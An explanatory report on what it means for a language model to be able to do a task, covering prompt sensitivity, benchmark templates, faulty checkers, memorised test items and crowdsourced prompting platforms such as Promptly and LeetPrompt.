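# Using crowdsourced human prompts to map what language models can do

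## What it means to say that a model can do a task

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and writes text to follow it. The prompt is all the text the model gets before it answers. The same model can solve a problem with one prompt and fail with another, so it is hard to say what a model can do.

Researchers mostly measure models with benchmarks, which are sets of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers. Most benchmarks use one fixed wording of each question for every model. In crowdsourcing, many people instead write their own prompts for a task, for example in a contest or on a public chat service, and researchers collect the prompts and the results.

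Neither method yields a clear finding until "can" is defined, and published work is often imprecise about its meaning. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, audited thousands of papers that test language models and estimated that 52.5% of the abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general, although the experiments covered only particular models. They argue that a claim about a capability is a claim about one testing configuration unless the paper reports how the testers got the performance.

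### One problem, from instruction to score

*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) includes a problem from MultiArith, a benchmark of multi-step school arithmetic, along with a model's answer. Adam buys two boxes of chocolates and five boxes of caramels, and every box holds four pieces. How many pieces does he have? The correct answer is 28.

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, call the problem on its own a query, and point out that one query can become many different inputs. An instruction template turns the query into an input. It is the fixed wording of a task, with a gap for each test item. The template that Kojima and colleagues used had "Q:", then the problem, then "A:", then the sentence "Let's think step by step." Given this input, text-davinci-002, a model OpenAI offered in 2022,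 multiplied 2 by 4 and 5 by 4, and added the results, 8 and 20. The researchers then sent the whole text back with one more line, "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and the model wrote 28.

The checker is the procedure that determines whether an output is correct. Here it was a few lines of code that took the first number in the final output and compared it with the answer key. This rule is crude, since it would take 375 as the answer if a model wrote "probably 375 and 376". Other tasks need other checkers, such as a set of tests for a computer program, a second model acting as judge, or a person.

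An attempt is one prompt sent to one model for one task, together with the output and the checker's result. Researchers run the template over every problem in the benchmark, and the score is the share of attempts that pass. Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can, through prompts, tools or other means, and in this example it consisted of choosing one sentence.

### Three claims in one sentence

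A model usually picks its words partly at random, so it may answer a prompt correctly once and fail the next time. In *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked two OpenAI models a set of PhD-level science questions, repeating each question 100 times per wording. When they counted a question as solved only if all 100 answers were right, the models barely beat random guessing under most of the wordings. When they required only 51 right answers, a standard that suits someone who asks repeatedly and takes the majority answer, the models did much better.

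A claim that a model can do a task needs a success rate and a threshold. Let p(prompt, task) be the share of repeated runs of a prompt whose output passes the checker, averaged over the questions if the task has many. Let τ be the lowest rate that counts as good enough. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses two thresholds. A task counts as impossible for the model if the probability of success is below a tiny value, and as reliably solvable if it is above a higher one. Between the two, a correct answer may be a lucky guess.

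"The model can do X" may then mean any of these:

1. Some prompt gets it done. There is at least one prompt for which p(prompt, task) ≥ τ.
2. A typical user's prompt gets it done. The average of p(prompt, task), taken over the prompts that a given group of users would write, is at least τ.
3. Nearly every reasonable prompt gets it done. For at least 95% (say) of the prompts that state the task properly, p(prompt, task) ≥ τ.

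If the average reaches the bar, at least one prompt must reach it too, so the typical-prompt claim implies the some-prompt claim. If nearly every reasonable prompt works, users who write reasonable prompts will get an average close to the bar or above it. Neither inference works in reverse. For example, in *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024), Falcon-Instruct-7b, a model from an older generation, scored 0.74 on a rhyming task with its best instruction template but averaged 0.17 over all the templates.

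The literature has not settled on one meaning. Harding and Sharadin suggest that machine learning practitioners mostly count a model as able to do something if there are some conditions in which it does so reliably. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) uses a stricter definition, under which a capability is present only if average performance over a range of questions and prompts stays above a baseline and survives small rewordings. It calls a capability latent if prompting or steering can bring it out, and absent if the model would need further training. A model that succeeds reliably under only one unusual prompt therefore has the capability under the first definition but has it only latently under the second, even if everyone agrees about its outputs.

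Which claim matters depends on who is asking. A risk assessor who wants to know whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a network needs the some-prompt claim, because an attacker can spend weeks looking for a prompt and needs only one. Harding and Sharadin note that for some harmful outputs, a single situation in which the model produces them may be cause for concern. The assessor would most like to establish that no such prompt exists, but according to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), current tests cannot in general rule out a given harmful capability.

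Companies that build models acknowledge the problem in their safety policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades these policies partly on whether the companies justify their elicitation as thorough enough to match the efforts of likely attackers. One company promised to use prompt engineering, further training and tools to avoid underestimating its model. Its policy scored 50% on that criterion because the company gave no evidence that these efforts were enough and did not relate them to what attackers might do.

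An ordinary user needs to know whether the model can do the task when given a typical prompt from people who write roughly as they do. A better prompt doesn't help someone who asks once, acts on the answer, and would never think of that prompt.

If a product inserts the user's input into a template that the builder wrote, only the best template matters, and Mizrahi and colleagues recommend using the maximum score. The builder must have the template that earned that score, and the researchers advise confirming it on fresh test questions. If users write their own prompts, as in a general chatbot, the builder needs something close to the nearly-every-prompt claim. Here Mizrahi and colleagues propose multiplying the best score by one minus the gap between the best and average scores, which lowers the rhyming model's score from 0.74 to about 0.32.

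### Why a failure proves less than a success

The claim that a model can do a task under some prompt is an existence claim, so one good example proves it. If a model repeatedly returns the right answer to Adam's problem under one prompt, and the checker is sound, then the model can do that problem under that prompt. If it returns a wrong answer, such as 20, we learn only that this prompt did not work this time, and there are always other prompts to try.

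A model may also fail an item for reasons unrelated to the prompt. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats a single failed item as an observation and not a diagnosis, since the cause may be an unstable output, an ambiguous question or an error in reading the answer. Errors in reading answers can affect most of a model's outputs. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) asked a large Qwen model to put its final answers inside a box, a typesetting command that marks the answer for the checker. On a benchmark of grade-school mathematics, the model left out the box in 31,129 of 38,251 outputs. A strict checker cannot read those outputs, so it fails them even when the number is right.

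Harding and Sharadin explain the general point using the distinction in linguistics between competence (what a system is able to do) and performance (what it does on a particular occasion). A system may perform poorly because of the test conditions, so poor performance does not show that it lacks the competence.

A correct output can also mislead, so the soundness of the check matters. Suppose a prompt tells the model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model writes 57 and the checker marks it correct, but this doesn't show that the model can add. Harding and Sharadin, who give this example, propose testing such cases by changing the input. Changes that matter to the task, such as replacing 23 with 24, should change the answer, while changes that don't, such as writing "plus" for the plus sign, should not. Their evaluation procedure discards every output that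 fails this sort of test and measures reliability on the rest. Changing the question also helps to expose memorised answers, since a model that has only seen the test questions in its training data will do badly on new ones. They concede that the method is rough, since in translation, for instance, almost any change to the input changes the task.

The asymmetry applies only to the some-prompt claim. It is reversed for the nearly-every-prompt claim, where a handful of reasonable prompts that keep failing is strong evidence against the claim and one success adds very little support. For the typical-prompt claim, successes and failures both count toward an average. A user can therefore learn quite a lot from a failed attempt even when a risk assessor would learn almost nothing from it.

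### "Let's think step by step"

The best-known illustration is the experiment that Adam's problem comes from. Kojima and colleagues first ran text-davinci-002 on MultiArith with a template that ended in "The answer (arabic numerals) is", which left the model little room to do anything but give a number. It scored 17.7%. With "Let's think step by step" in the template, the same model scored 78.7% on the same problems. On GSM8K, a harder set of grade-school math problems, the score rose from 10.4% to 40.7%. A tester who had only the first template would have concluded that the model could not do multi-step arithmetic.

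The phrase did little for small models, and it lowered the score on a benchmark of everyday common sense from 68.8% to 64.6%. Scores also depended on the exact wording. On MultiArith, "Let's think" alone gave 57.5%, and "Abrakadabra!" gave 15.5%.

The model could do better than 78.7%. Kojima and colleagues got 93.0% by putting eight worked examples, with the reasoning written out, before each problem. Later in 2022, *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* used software to search for a better trigger sentence and reached 82.0% without any examples. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), which introduced the worked-example method, had already concluded that standard prompting gives only a lower bound on what a model can do. The higher scores from better prompts are also lower bounds.

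The phrase has now lost most of its effect. Since late 2024 developers have released reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, without being told to. *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) tested the near-identical "Think step by step" on three of them, with 25 runs for each of 198 science questions. Compared with a request to answer directly, accuracy rose by 2.9% for o3-mini and 3.1% for o4-mini, and fell by 3.3% for Gemini Flash 2.5. The answers took 20 to 80% longer.

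Ariel and colleagues tested the exact 2022 phrase again and found that its measured benefit depends on what it is compared with. They gave competition mathematics problems to Qwen4-Max, a commercial flagship model, with its reasoning mode switched off. When told to give only the final answer, the model still wrote a long reply to 79% of the questions, and the phrase added 2.7 points compared with those replies. The researchers then wrote the opening of the answer themselves and let the model add at most 16 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The phrase added 16.0 points compared with these shortened answers.

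Writing out the steps still helps, but current models do it under almost any prompt, whereas in 2022 a tester had to find a prompt that triggered it. Testers still need to report their set-up, because some flagship models let users switch the reasoning off and others no longer do. Gringras and Salahshoor found that only 21.2% of full-text papers on reasoning models disclose whether the reasoning was on.

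### One author's prompt and many people's prompts

Kojima and colleagues tested sixteen trigger sentences on MultiArith, including "Let's think step by step", and two of the best came from other groups. "First," which scored 77.3%, came from work on controlling robots. "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps", which scored 72.2%, came from researchers who had published it in 2021 without measuring it across a range of tasks. People with different purposes had found prompts that worked, while a benchmark's own template could still produce scores near 18%.

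Crowdsourcing tests many prompts for a task, whereas a benchmark author tests one. Mizrahi and colleagues note that widely used benchmarks such as BIG-bench and HELM have a single instruction template per task and use it for every model. Such a benchmark reports p(prompt, task) for one prompt. That number is a lower bound for the some-prompt claim and a single data point for the typical-prompt claim, and it doesn't show how much p varies between prompts.

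If a hundred contributors each write a prompt for the same task, the best prompt can raise the lower bound on what the model can do, once someone has rerun it to check that the result wasn't luck. The average result estimates how well similar people would do, and the share of prompts that meet the required standard helps test the claim that the model can do the task with nearly every prompt. The prompts are not a random sample, because people copy what has worked for others, and programmers will write different prompts than nurses would.

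## How a fixed set of instructions distorts a score

The same instruction template can help one model and hurt another, so giving it to every model can make a comparison unfair. Prompt sensitivity is how much a model's score changes when the wording of the instructions changes but the task stays the same.

A fixed template can produce a misleading score for several reasons. The wording may suit some models better than others. It may lead a model to write its answer in a form that the checker cannot read. It may also have appeared in a model's training data, so that the model does better with it than with other wordings of the same task. Many studies measure these effects together, which helps explain why they disagree about how sensitive models are to wording.

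### Wording that suits one model better than another

The study by Mizrahi and colleagues was the first large test of how much a benchmark's choice of template matters. The researchers tested sixteen open models on 39 tasks, and four OpenAI models on a smaller scale. Ten of the tasks came from LMENTRY, a set of simple language exercises such as writing a word without a given letter, and the other 29 came from the Lite and Hard subsets of BIG-bench. The models all date from 2023 or earlier, so the study's numbers are now out of date.

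For LMENTRY and BIG-bench Hard, GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the paraphrases from the original templates. Sometimes it rephrased a template, and sometimes it described the task and then wrote new templates from the description, either in one go or over three separate calls. This produced about 5,000 templates. A member of the team read them all and removed any that were incoherent or didn't fit the task, which left 90% of the templates for LMENTRY and 84% for BIG-bench Hard. A second person checked a sample of 375, and both readers accepted more than 85% of it. Each task ended up with roughly 200 usable templates, and the models answered 100 test items with each one, producing about 6.5 million outputs in total.

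The researchers then asked whether different templates rank the models in the same order. They used Kendall's W, a statistic for agreement between judges, with the templates as the judges. Suppose m templates each rank n models. Add up the ranks that each model receives to get its rank sum R, and let R̄ be the average of these sums. Then

W = 12 × Σ(R − R̄)² / (m² × (n³ − n))

W is 1 if every template gives the same order, and it approaches 0 as the orders disagree. Here is a case with three templates and three models:

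| Model | Template 1 | Template 2 | Template 3 | Rank sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 |

The average rank sum is 6, and the squared deviations are 1, 0 and 1, for a total of 2. So W = 12 × 2 / (9 × 24) = 0.11. Two of the three templates agree completely, but the one that reverses the order brings W close to zero. If all three had agreed, the rank sums would have been 3, 6 and 9, and W would have been 1.

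W ranged from 0.27 to 0.54 on the LMENTRY tasks and from 0.63 to 0.87 on BIG-bench Hard. Only two of these 25 tasks reached what the researchers count as strong agreement. On one BIG-bench Hard task, the model T0pp ranked first of eleven under one paraphrase and ninth under another. That example is extreme because the researchers picked the two templates that disagreed most. Chance alone would reorder some closely matched models, since 200 templates give about 20,000 pairs and a score based on 100 items has a standard error of up to five points.

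Small edits to an instruction can change a model's score substantially. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" in LMENTRY templates lowered the accuracy of Flan-T5-large by 28 points on average, but raised that of Flan-T5-XL, a bigger model of the same family, by 46. On a task that asks which of two words is longer, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 4% when the template presented the words without quotation marks and 70% when it included them. A benchmark's wording can therefore favour a model by accident. On one LMENTRY task, Alpaca-13B scored 1.8 standard deviations higher with the original templates than its average over the paraphrases, while MPT-7B scored 2.0 lower than its own average.

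Mizrahi and colleagues compute their best and average scores over the whole set of paraphrases. If ε(i) is the model's accuracy on the task with template i, and there are k templates, then

MaxP = the largest ε(i)

AvgP = (1/k) × Σ ε(i)

MaxP helps show whether a model can do a task with some prompt, though picking the best of 200 noisy scores biases it upward. AvgP helps show how well the model does with a typical prompt, to the extent that the paraphrases resemble what users write. The two measures can lead to different conclusions. Across LMENTRY, models built on LLaMA did about as well as models built on T5 by MaxP but worse by AvgP, because the LLaMA-based models failed almost completely under many of the paraphrases. Scores from the original templates don't provide either measure. For the four OpenAI models, the original templates scored above the estimated average in 72.5% of cases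 and below the estimated maximum.

The same change of prompt format can also help one newer model and hurt another. *A Benchmark on LLM-Based Power Flow Computation* (2026) gave models a small electrical network to solve. One format change raised the average error of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 0.257 to 0.445 and lowered that of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 0.772 to 0.672. Gemini stayed ahead, but the gap between the two models shrank by more than half. On nine tasks from LegalBench, a benchmark of legal reasoning, GPT-5.4 trailed a rule-based program by more than Anthropic's models did. In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), who work for the company that makes the program, attribute most of the difference between GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's models to the prompt format.

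Why would two prompts with the same meaning get different answers? Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, looked inside eleven small open models. A language model turns a prompt into a vector (a long list of numbers) and transforms the vector layer by layer before it predicts the next token. If h₀ and h₁ are the vectors for two prompts and P is the probability of the correct answer, then to a first approximation

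|log P(h₁) − log P(h₀)| ≤ ‖gradient of log P at h₀‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖

The gradient measures how strongly the prediction reacts to a small change in the vector, and the last factor is the distance between the two prompts. Liu and Chu also studied an image classifier for comparison, in which pictures of the same kind of object moved closer together through most of the network. In the language models, prompts with the same meaning started close together and then moved apart, so the limit on the right stayed high. A high limit allows a large difference in predictions but doesn't prove there is one. However, when the researchers made the two vectors identical at a chosen layer, the models became less sensitive to wording, as expected under this account.

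Small changes to a prompt template affect some models more than others. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared how much 50 open models' internal responses to combinations of words changed when the template changed slightly, for instance from "Answers" to "ANSWERS". The responses changed less in larger models and in models fine-tuned to follow instructions. Putting worked examples in the prompt also reduced the changes. A fixed template without examples is therefore likely to be least reliable for small models and for models without such fine-tuning.

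### Answers that the checker cannot read

Many of these studies used strict checkers. Mizrahi and colleagues, for example, required an exact text match on BIG-bench. Such checkers mark a correct answer wrong if its format is wrong, as happened with Qwen's missing boxes.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested how much of the reported sensitivity comes from how answers are graded. They ran seven models on six benchmarks with twelve templates each, then graded the outputs both with each benchmark's conventional method and with a judging model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. For multiple-choice questions, the conventional method counted the option the model gave the highest probability as its answer, regardless of what the model would write. The judging model was given the question, the reference answer and the model's output, and decided whether the output matched the reference.

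Gemma-2, a Google model with nine billion parameters, answered the school science questions in ARC-Challenge under each of the twelve templates. With the conventional method, its accuracy ranged from 0.25, the score expected from guessing among four options, to 0.90, with a standard deviation of 0.28. When the judging model checked the answers instead, the standard deviation was 0.005. The rankings of the four open models also became more consistent, as the average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

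The wording of the templates may explain how this happens. One contains an instruction to reply "I have chosen option" followed by the choice, and another numbers the options 1 to 4 and ends with "Response:". If a model is about to write "I have chosen option B", its most likely next word is "I", so the probabilities of the bare options at that point are weak evidence of which one it would choose.

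Three undergraduates graded a sample of the answers by hand and mostly agreed with the judging model. A second judging model gave nearly the same results on ARC-Challenge. But a judging model isn't always necessary. For MATH, a set of competition problems, the conventional checker could already match equivalent formulas, and its rankings were as consistent as the judge's.

Hua and colleagues conclude that much of the reported sensitivity is an artefact of evaluation, including in two older models they tested, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct. This is convincing for the benchmarks whose conventional checkers break easily. But on the multiple-choice benchmarks, they changed both the grader and the form of the answers. The conventional method let the models write nothing, while the judging model graded answers they had written out, so some of the improvement may come from the writing.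 The judge also didn't make every ranking stable. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the rank correlation for the four open models rose from 0.15 to only 0.50.

A checker can also reject correct work however the prompt is worded. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real programming problems, and until 2026 developers routinely reported scores on it. The model gets a program's code and a description of a fault in it, writes a repair, and succeeds if the repaired program passes tests that the model can't see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or the description for 59.4% of the 138.

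In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required specific implementation details. In one problem, the task is to make a program that draws diagrams of code read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called get_annotation, which the description doesn't mention, so a correct repair that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that weren't in the description. One description covers a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests cover three.

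The audited problems were a hard subset, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. It comes to about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, and much of the gap to 100% may have been due to the tests. Collecting prompts from many people would not have fixed this, since the same tests would have rejected correct repairs produced with those prompts too.

OpenAI at first recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. Later that year it withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Engineers judged that in 9.4% of the tasks the main problem was tests that check too little, so an incomplete repair can pass. Checker error can therefore make a model look better or worse than it is.

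### Wording seen in training

Developers fine-tune models on large collections of tasks with written instructions, and a benchmark's template, or one much like it, may have been in that collection. *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models* (2023) tested whether this affects scores. Thirty-six graduate students in language processing wrote new instructions across 75 tasks, and the study compared how three families of models (Flan, Alpaca and T0) did with these and with instructions from their training. All three did consistently worse with the new ones. Mizrahi and colleagues used some of the new instructions for their BIG-bench Lite tasks because people had written them after the models' training. The models' rankings still varied with the instruction on many tasks, with W as low as 0.32, so familiar wording can't fully explain prompt sensitivity.

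The wording of the questions, like the wording of the template, can leak into training. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025), two seven-billion-parameter models lost 6 to 10 points on ARC when the questions were reworded. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reworded questions from four benchmarks and tested 13 models on them. On GSM8K, which has been public since 2021, every model's average accuracy across the different wordings was 3.3 to 6.4 points lower than its accuracy on the original.

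Memorization of the original questions would produce this pattern, but so would faulty paraphrases. Human annotators judged that between 2 and 8% of the rewritten questions, depending on the benchmark, were not exactly equivalent to the originals. When Faghih and colleagues took the most common grade across all wordings of each question, most of the loss on GSM8K disappeared, which suggests that a few bad or awkward paraphrases per question explain a good part of it.

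The SWE-bench audit gives clearer evidence of memorization. OpenAI used one model to question others about the benchmark. Given only a problem's identification number, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of its description and the official repair, including line numbers. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 also reproduced official repairs from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors thought nearly impossible. The tests for one of these require a parameter that isn't in the description, and GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that a later version of the software has it. Remembering the published repair can therefore help a model pass a faulty test that can reject a repair produced without that knowledge.

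### Steady averages and unstable answers

Even when the checker is sound and the average score barely changes, the grade on a single question may still differ from one template to another. Hua and colleagues had people grade the answers to 50 questions per benchmark, each asked with all twelve templates. Over all six benchmarks, 73% of the questions got the same grade under every template. The figure was 86% on ARC-Challenge and 52% on GPQA Diamond, where the answers came from Gemma-2.

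The researchers count these figures as evidence of stability, which is reasonable when comparing average scores. If a change of template makes the model get ten more questions wrong and ten others right, its score stays the same. But the average doesn't show whether the model can answer a particular question, and on GPQA Diamond the answer depended on the template for almost half of the questions. Gemma-2 is a small model and these questions are very hard, so it may often have been guessing, and a guess can change with any change in the prompt.

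Stronger models show the same thing to a lesser degree. Faghih and colleagues graded answers to SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, as correct, incorrect or not attempted. GPT-4.1 got 38.3% right with the original wording and 38.4% when each question was scored by its most common grade across all the wordings. But the most common grade differed from the original grade on 13.9% of the questions, and 29.7% of the questions got at least two different grades. The researchers turned off random sampling, so the wording is the likely cause.

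They suggest reporting two numbers alongside the average: the share of questions the model answers correctly under at least one wording, and the share it answers correctly under all of them. These correspond to the some-prompt and nearly-every-prompt claims, applied to single questions. Both depend on how many wordings the tester tries, since each extra wording can only raise the first number and lower the second.

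A different measure asks how much of the variation in a model's results is due to wording. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, score each answer as 1 or 0 and split the variance in two:

total variance = variance between questions + average variance within a question

Suppose a model gets one question right under both of two wordings, and another question right under only one of them. The four scores are 1, 1, 1 and 0, with a variance of 0.1875. The questions' average scores are 1 and 0.5, so the difference between the questions accounts for 0.0625 of that variance. The remaining 0.125, or two thirds of the total, comes from the wording. In tests by Romanou and colleagues, the wording's share was around half for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. They ran each prompt only once, so these shares include any randomness in the models'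 output, and the true shares may be lower.

Embedding models turn texts into vectors rather than writing answers, so unreadable answers can't affect their scores. Software compares the vectors to find texts with similar meanings. Many of these models also accept an instruction that describes the task. *One prompt is not enough* (Kostiuk and Enevoldsen, 2026) tested six of them on eleven datasets with about 40 instructions each. The median coefficient of variation (the standard deviation of the scores divided by their average) was moderate, between 2 and 6%, but it reached 30 to 45% for some combinations of model and task.

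The published scores each came from a single default instruction. They were sometimes far below what the model achieved with most other instructions and sometimes near the top of its range, but for most models they tended to be above the median. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen point out that this could happen without cheating, since a developer may simply report the instruction that worked best during development. If bge-large, normally fifth, uses its best instructions while the other models keep their defaults, it moves up to third. If one model uses its best instructions and the others use their worst, any of the six can come first, including the one that is normally last. No public leaderboard works that way, so this last case is an upper limit on how much selective reporting could change the rankings.

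All six models are small, with at most 0.6 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to large language models. But the models were sensitive to the prompt even though there were no answers to misread, which shows that reading answers more accurately can't remove all prompt sensitivity.

### Results for reasoning models

Reasoning models might be less sensitive to wording, since they work through the question before they answer. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight of them 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test with three different prompts. One prompt asked for the answer, another gave the model the role of an expert instructor and laid out a method, and the third allowed only a single letter as the reply. None of the eight models' overall scores differed significantly between prompts. GPT-5 scored between 98.6 and 98.8%, and Claude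 Opus 4 between 97.8 and 98.0%.

A model that gets 98% of the questions right has almost no room to do better with another prompt, so this test could only have found a prompt that lowered the score. Two small models in the study scored around 60%, so they had more room to improve. The differences between prompts were not significant for them either, but their results varied too much for Ku to show that the prompts were equivalent.

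*Brittlebench* is less reassuring. Romanou and colleagues changed the prompts of six multiple-choice benchmarks in several ways and recorded the largest drop in score for each kind of change. For changes to single words, such as typing errors and odd spacing, the average drop was 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 for GPT-5. For paraphrases, it was 0.4 points for Claude and 5.7 for GPT-5. A single change altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases.

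These are the worst cases within each kind of change, so a typical typing error lowers the score less. GPT-5 also ran with its reasoning set to the minimum, and might have lost less accuracy with more. But when the researchers let Claude Opus 4.5 reason step by step, its accuracy rose while its average loss from damaged wording fell only from 2.8 to 2.4 points. Faghih and colleagues found that Qwen 3 models gave more consistent answers with reasoning switched on, but that many answers still changed with the wording.

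When a current flagship model has reasoning on and the checker can read its answers, rewording the instruction without introducing typing errors probably changes the average score by a few points at most. Careless typing, which is found in users' prompts but not in benchmark templates, can lower the score more.

### Templates written by many people

One remedy for a narrow set of templates is to ask more people to write them. PromptSource, an open tool released in 2022, lets contributors write and share templates for existing datasets. It soon held more than 2,000 templates for about 170 datasets, or around a dozen each. Natural Instructions, from the same period, began with 61 tasks and reused the instructions that dataset makers had given their human workers. Community contributors helped its successor, Super-NaturalInstructions, grow to more than 1,600 tasks. Each task has one written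 definition along with some examples, so the collection added many more tasks than wordings.

Developers used both collections to train models as well as test them. T0pp, the model that fell from first to ninth place, was trained on PromptSource templates. Training on many wordings should make a model less sensitive to changes in wording, and Hua and colleagues give this as a reason to doubt the high sensitivity in earlier reports. But a model trained on the collected templates has already seen them, so they are a less useful test of how it handles new wording.

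A larger set of paraphrases also covers a narrower range of prompts than its size suggests, because a paraphrase has to keep the meaning of the original and researchers discard the ones that don't. Hua and colleagues' twelve multiple-choice templates are all differently worded instructions to pick the best option. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen's instructions average about eight words. None of these sets includes prompts that break the problem into parts, supply a worked example or warn about a common mistake, although people often try these approaches when they are free to solve a task in their own way.

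Adding an instruction about method can affect a score much more than swapping in a synonym. In 2022, adding "Let's think step by step" produced a large gain, but a more recent instruction about method lowered accuracy. Simpson and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 to apply rules with nested exceptions to 68 invented cases about the certification of spacecraft. With the basic prompt it got 61 right, and all seven errors were wrongful rejections. The researchers then told it to consider each exemption separately, the step it had been missing. Wrongful rejections fell to four, but the model now wrongly approved 20 cases, and its accuracy dropped from 90% to 65%.

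## How a platform collects many people's attempts at the same task

A platform gives many people the same task, lets them write prompts to solve it in their own way, grades the outputs with the same checker, and records every attempt.

### The attempt loop

Promptly is a website on which programming students practise writing prompts. Denny, Luxton-Reilly and colleagues (2023), in *Promptly*, describe how it works. One of its problems goes like this:

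1. An instructor posts a task with a set of tests. Here the task is to get a program that takes five scores, drops the highest and the lowest, and averages the other three.
2. The student sees examples but no written description. A picture shows five judges holding up score cards, two of them crossed out. Below it are some inputs with their outputs, such as 8.0, 9.5, 7.5, 6.0 and 9.0, which give 8.17.
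3. The student writes a prompt that begins "Write a Python program that".
4. Promptly adds an instruction to reply with code only, and sends the whole text to a language model.
5. The checker runs the model's program on the tests.
6. If the program passes, the student goes on to the next problem. If it fails, the student sees the first failed test, edits the prompt and tries again.
7. Promptly stores the prompt, the model's response and the test results, whether or not the program passed.

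*Prompt Problems* (Denny, Luxton-Reilly and colleagues, 2024) quotes some of the attempts at this task. One student thought each score had to lie within 0.5 of the one before, and wrote a 101-word prompt asking for the wrong program. Another typed out the three examples, asked the model to "replicate this program", and sent the same prompt four times without success. The shortest prompt that worked was 25 words and asked for "the average of the 3 median numbers".

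Researchers need the failed prompts to work out how hard the task was. Twenty students in an introductory course solved it, after 7.5 submissions on average, and about eleven others tried and gave up. If Promptly had kept only the prompts that worked, researchers couldn't distinguish this problem from one that every student solved on the first attempt.

Using the log as evidence about a model also requires knowing which model it was and what text the platform added. The button on Promptly was labeled "Click here to ask ChatGPT!", but in 2023 it sent the prompt to text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. The designers had tried the newer gpt-3.5-turbo but found it often put other text around its code, even when told not to.

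### LeetPrompt

Promptly is for teaching, while LeetPrompt uses a similar loop to study language models and the people who prompt them. Santy, Bharadwaj and colleagues presented *LeetPrompt* in July 2023 at a workshop on AI and human-computer interaction. According to the workshop's *call for participation* (2023), papers were two to eight pages long and went through double-blind review. The *LeetPrompt* abstract lists seven findings without effect sizes and doesn't name the individual problems.

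Twenty people worked on ten problems from biology, physics, mathematics, programming and general knowledge. They sent 1,178 instructions to GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, and the platform graded the results automatically. Each problem received an average of about 118 instructions, or about six from each person if everyone tried every problem.

The participants found working instructions for all ten problems, including some that the problem setters had thought unlikely to be solved. The automatic methods that Santy and colleagues tried did not succeed on all ten. The participants' success supports the claim that some prompt can get GPT-4 to solve each of these problems, provided the winning instructions would work again. It also suggests that people who set a problem can misjudge whether a model can solve it.

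Many of the participants' strategies failed. Santy and colleagues take this as a sign that people have mistaken ideas about how the model works. That is plausible, but a prompt can also fail because the participant misunderstood the problem. The student who wrote 101 words about the judges had misunderstood the picture, and a better understanding of language models wouldn't have helped. Researchers could separate the two causes by asking participants to describe the problem in their own words before they start prompting.

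People with experience in prompting or in mathematics spent significantly more time on the platform. If they also sent more instructions, they are overrepresented in the collection. An average over all 1,178 instructions would then describe the most persistent people better than the typical ones. Averaging within each person first would fix this.

Participants also said that they got better with each problem they solved. The log records how many attempts each problem took, so it could provide a firmer test of this. But the order of the problems would have to vary between participants, or needing fewer attempts on an easy final problem would look like improvement.

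### What twenty people and ten problems can support

A study of this size can show that a working prompt exists, because only one person needs to find it. It gives much less information about how often people succeed. If ten of the twenty participants solve a problem, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate among similar people runs from about 30% to 70%, which is too wide to distinguish a fairly hard problem from a fairly easy one.

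Twenty people may also all miss a useful approach. If one person in twenty would think of it, the chance that none of the participants does is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. With 80 participants, the chance is below 2%. StudentEval, a 2023 collection of beginners' programming prompts, had 80 contributors.

Ten problems is also a small sample. Even if a quarter of the problems in some large pool were beyond GPT-4, a random draw of ten would contain only solvable ones about 6% of the time, so a perfect result makes such a pool unlikely but doesn't rule it out. This calculation doesn't apply when setters choose the problems by hand, as they usually do. With an average of two problems per domain, the study also can't show whether GPT-4 was better at physics than at biology.

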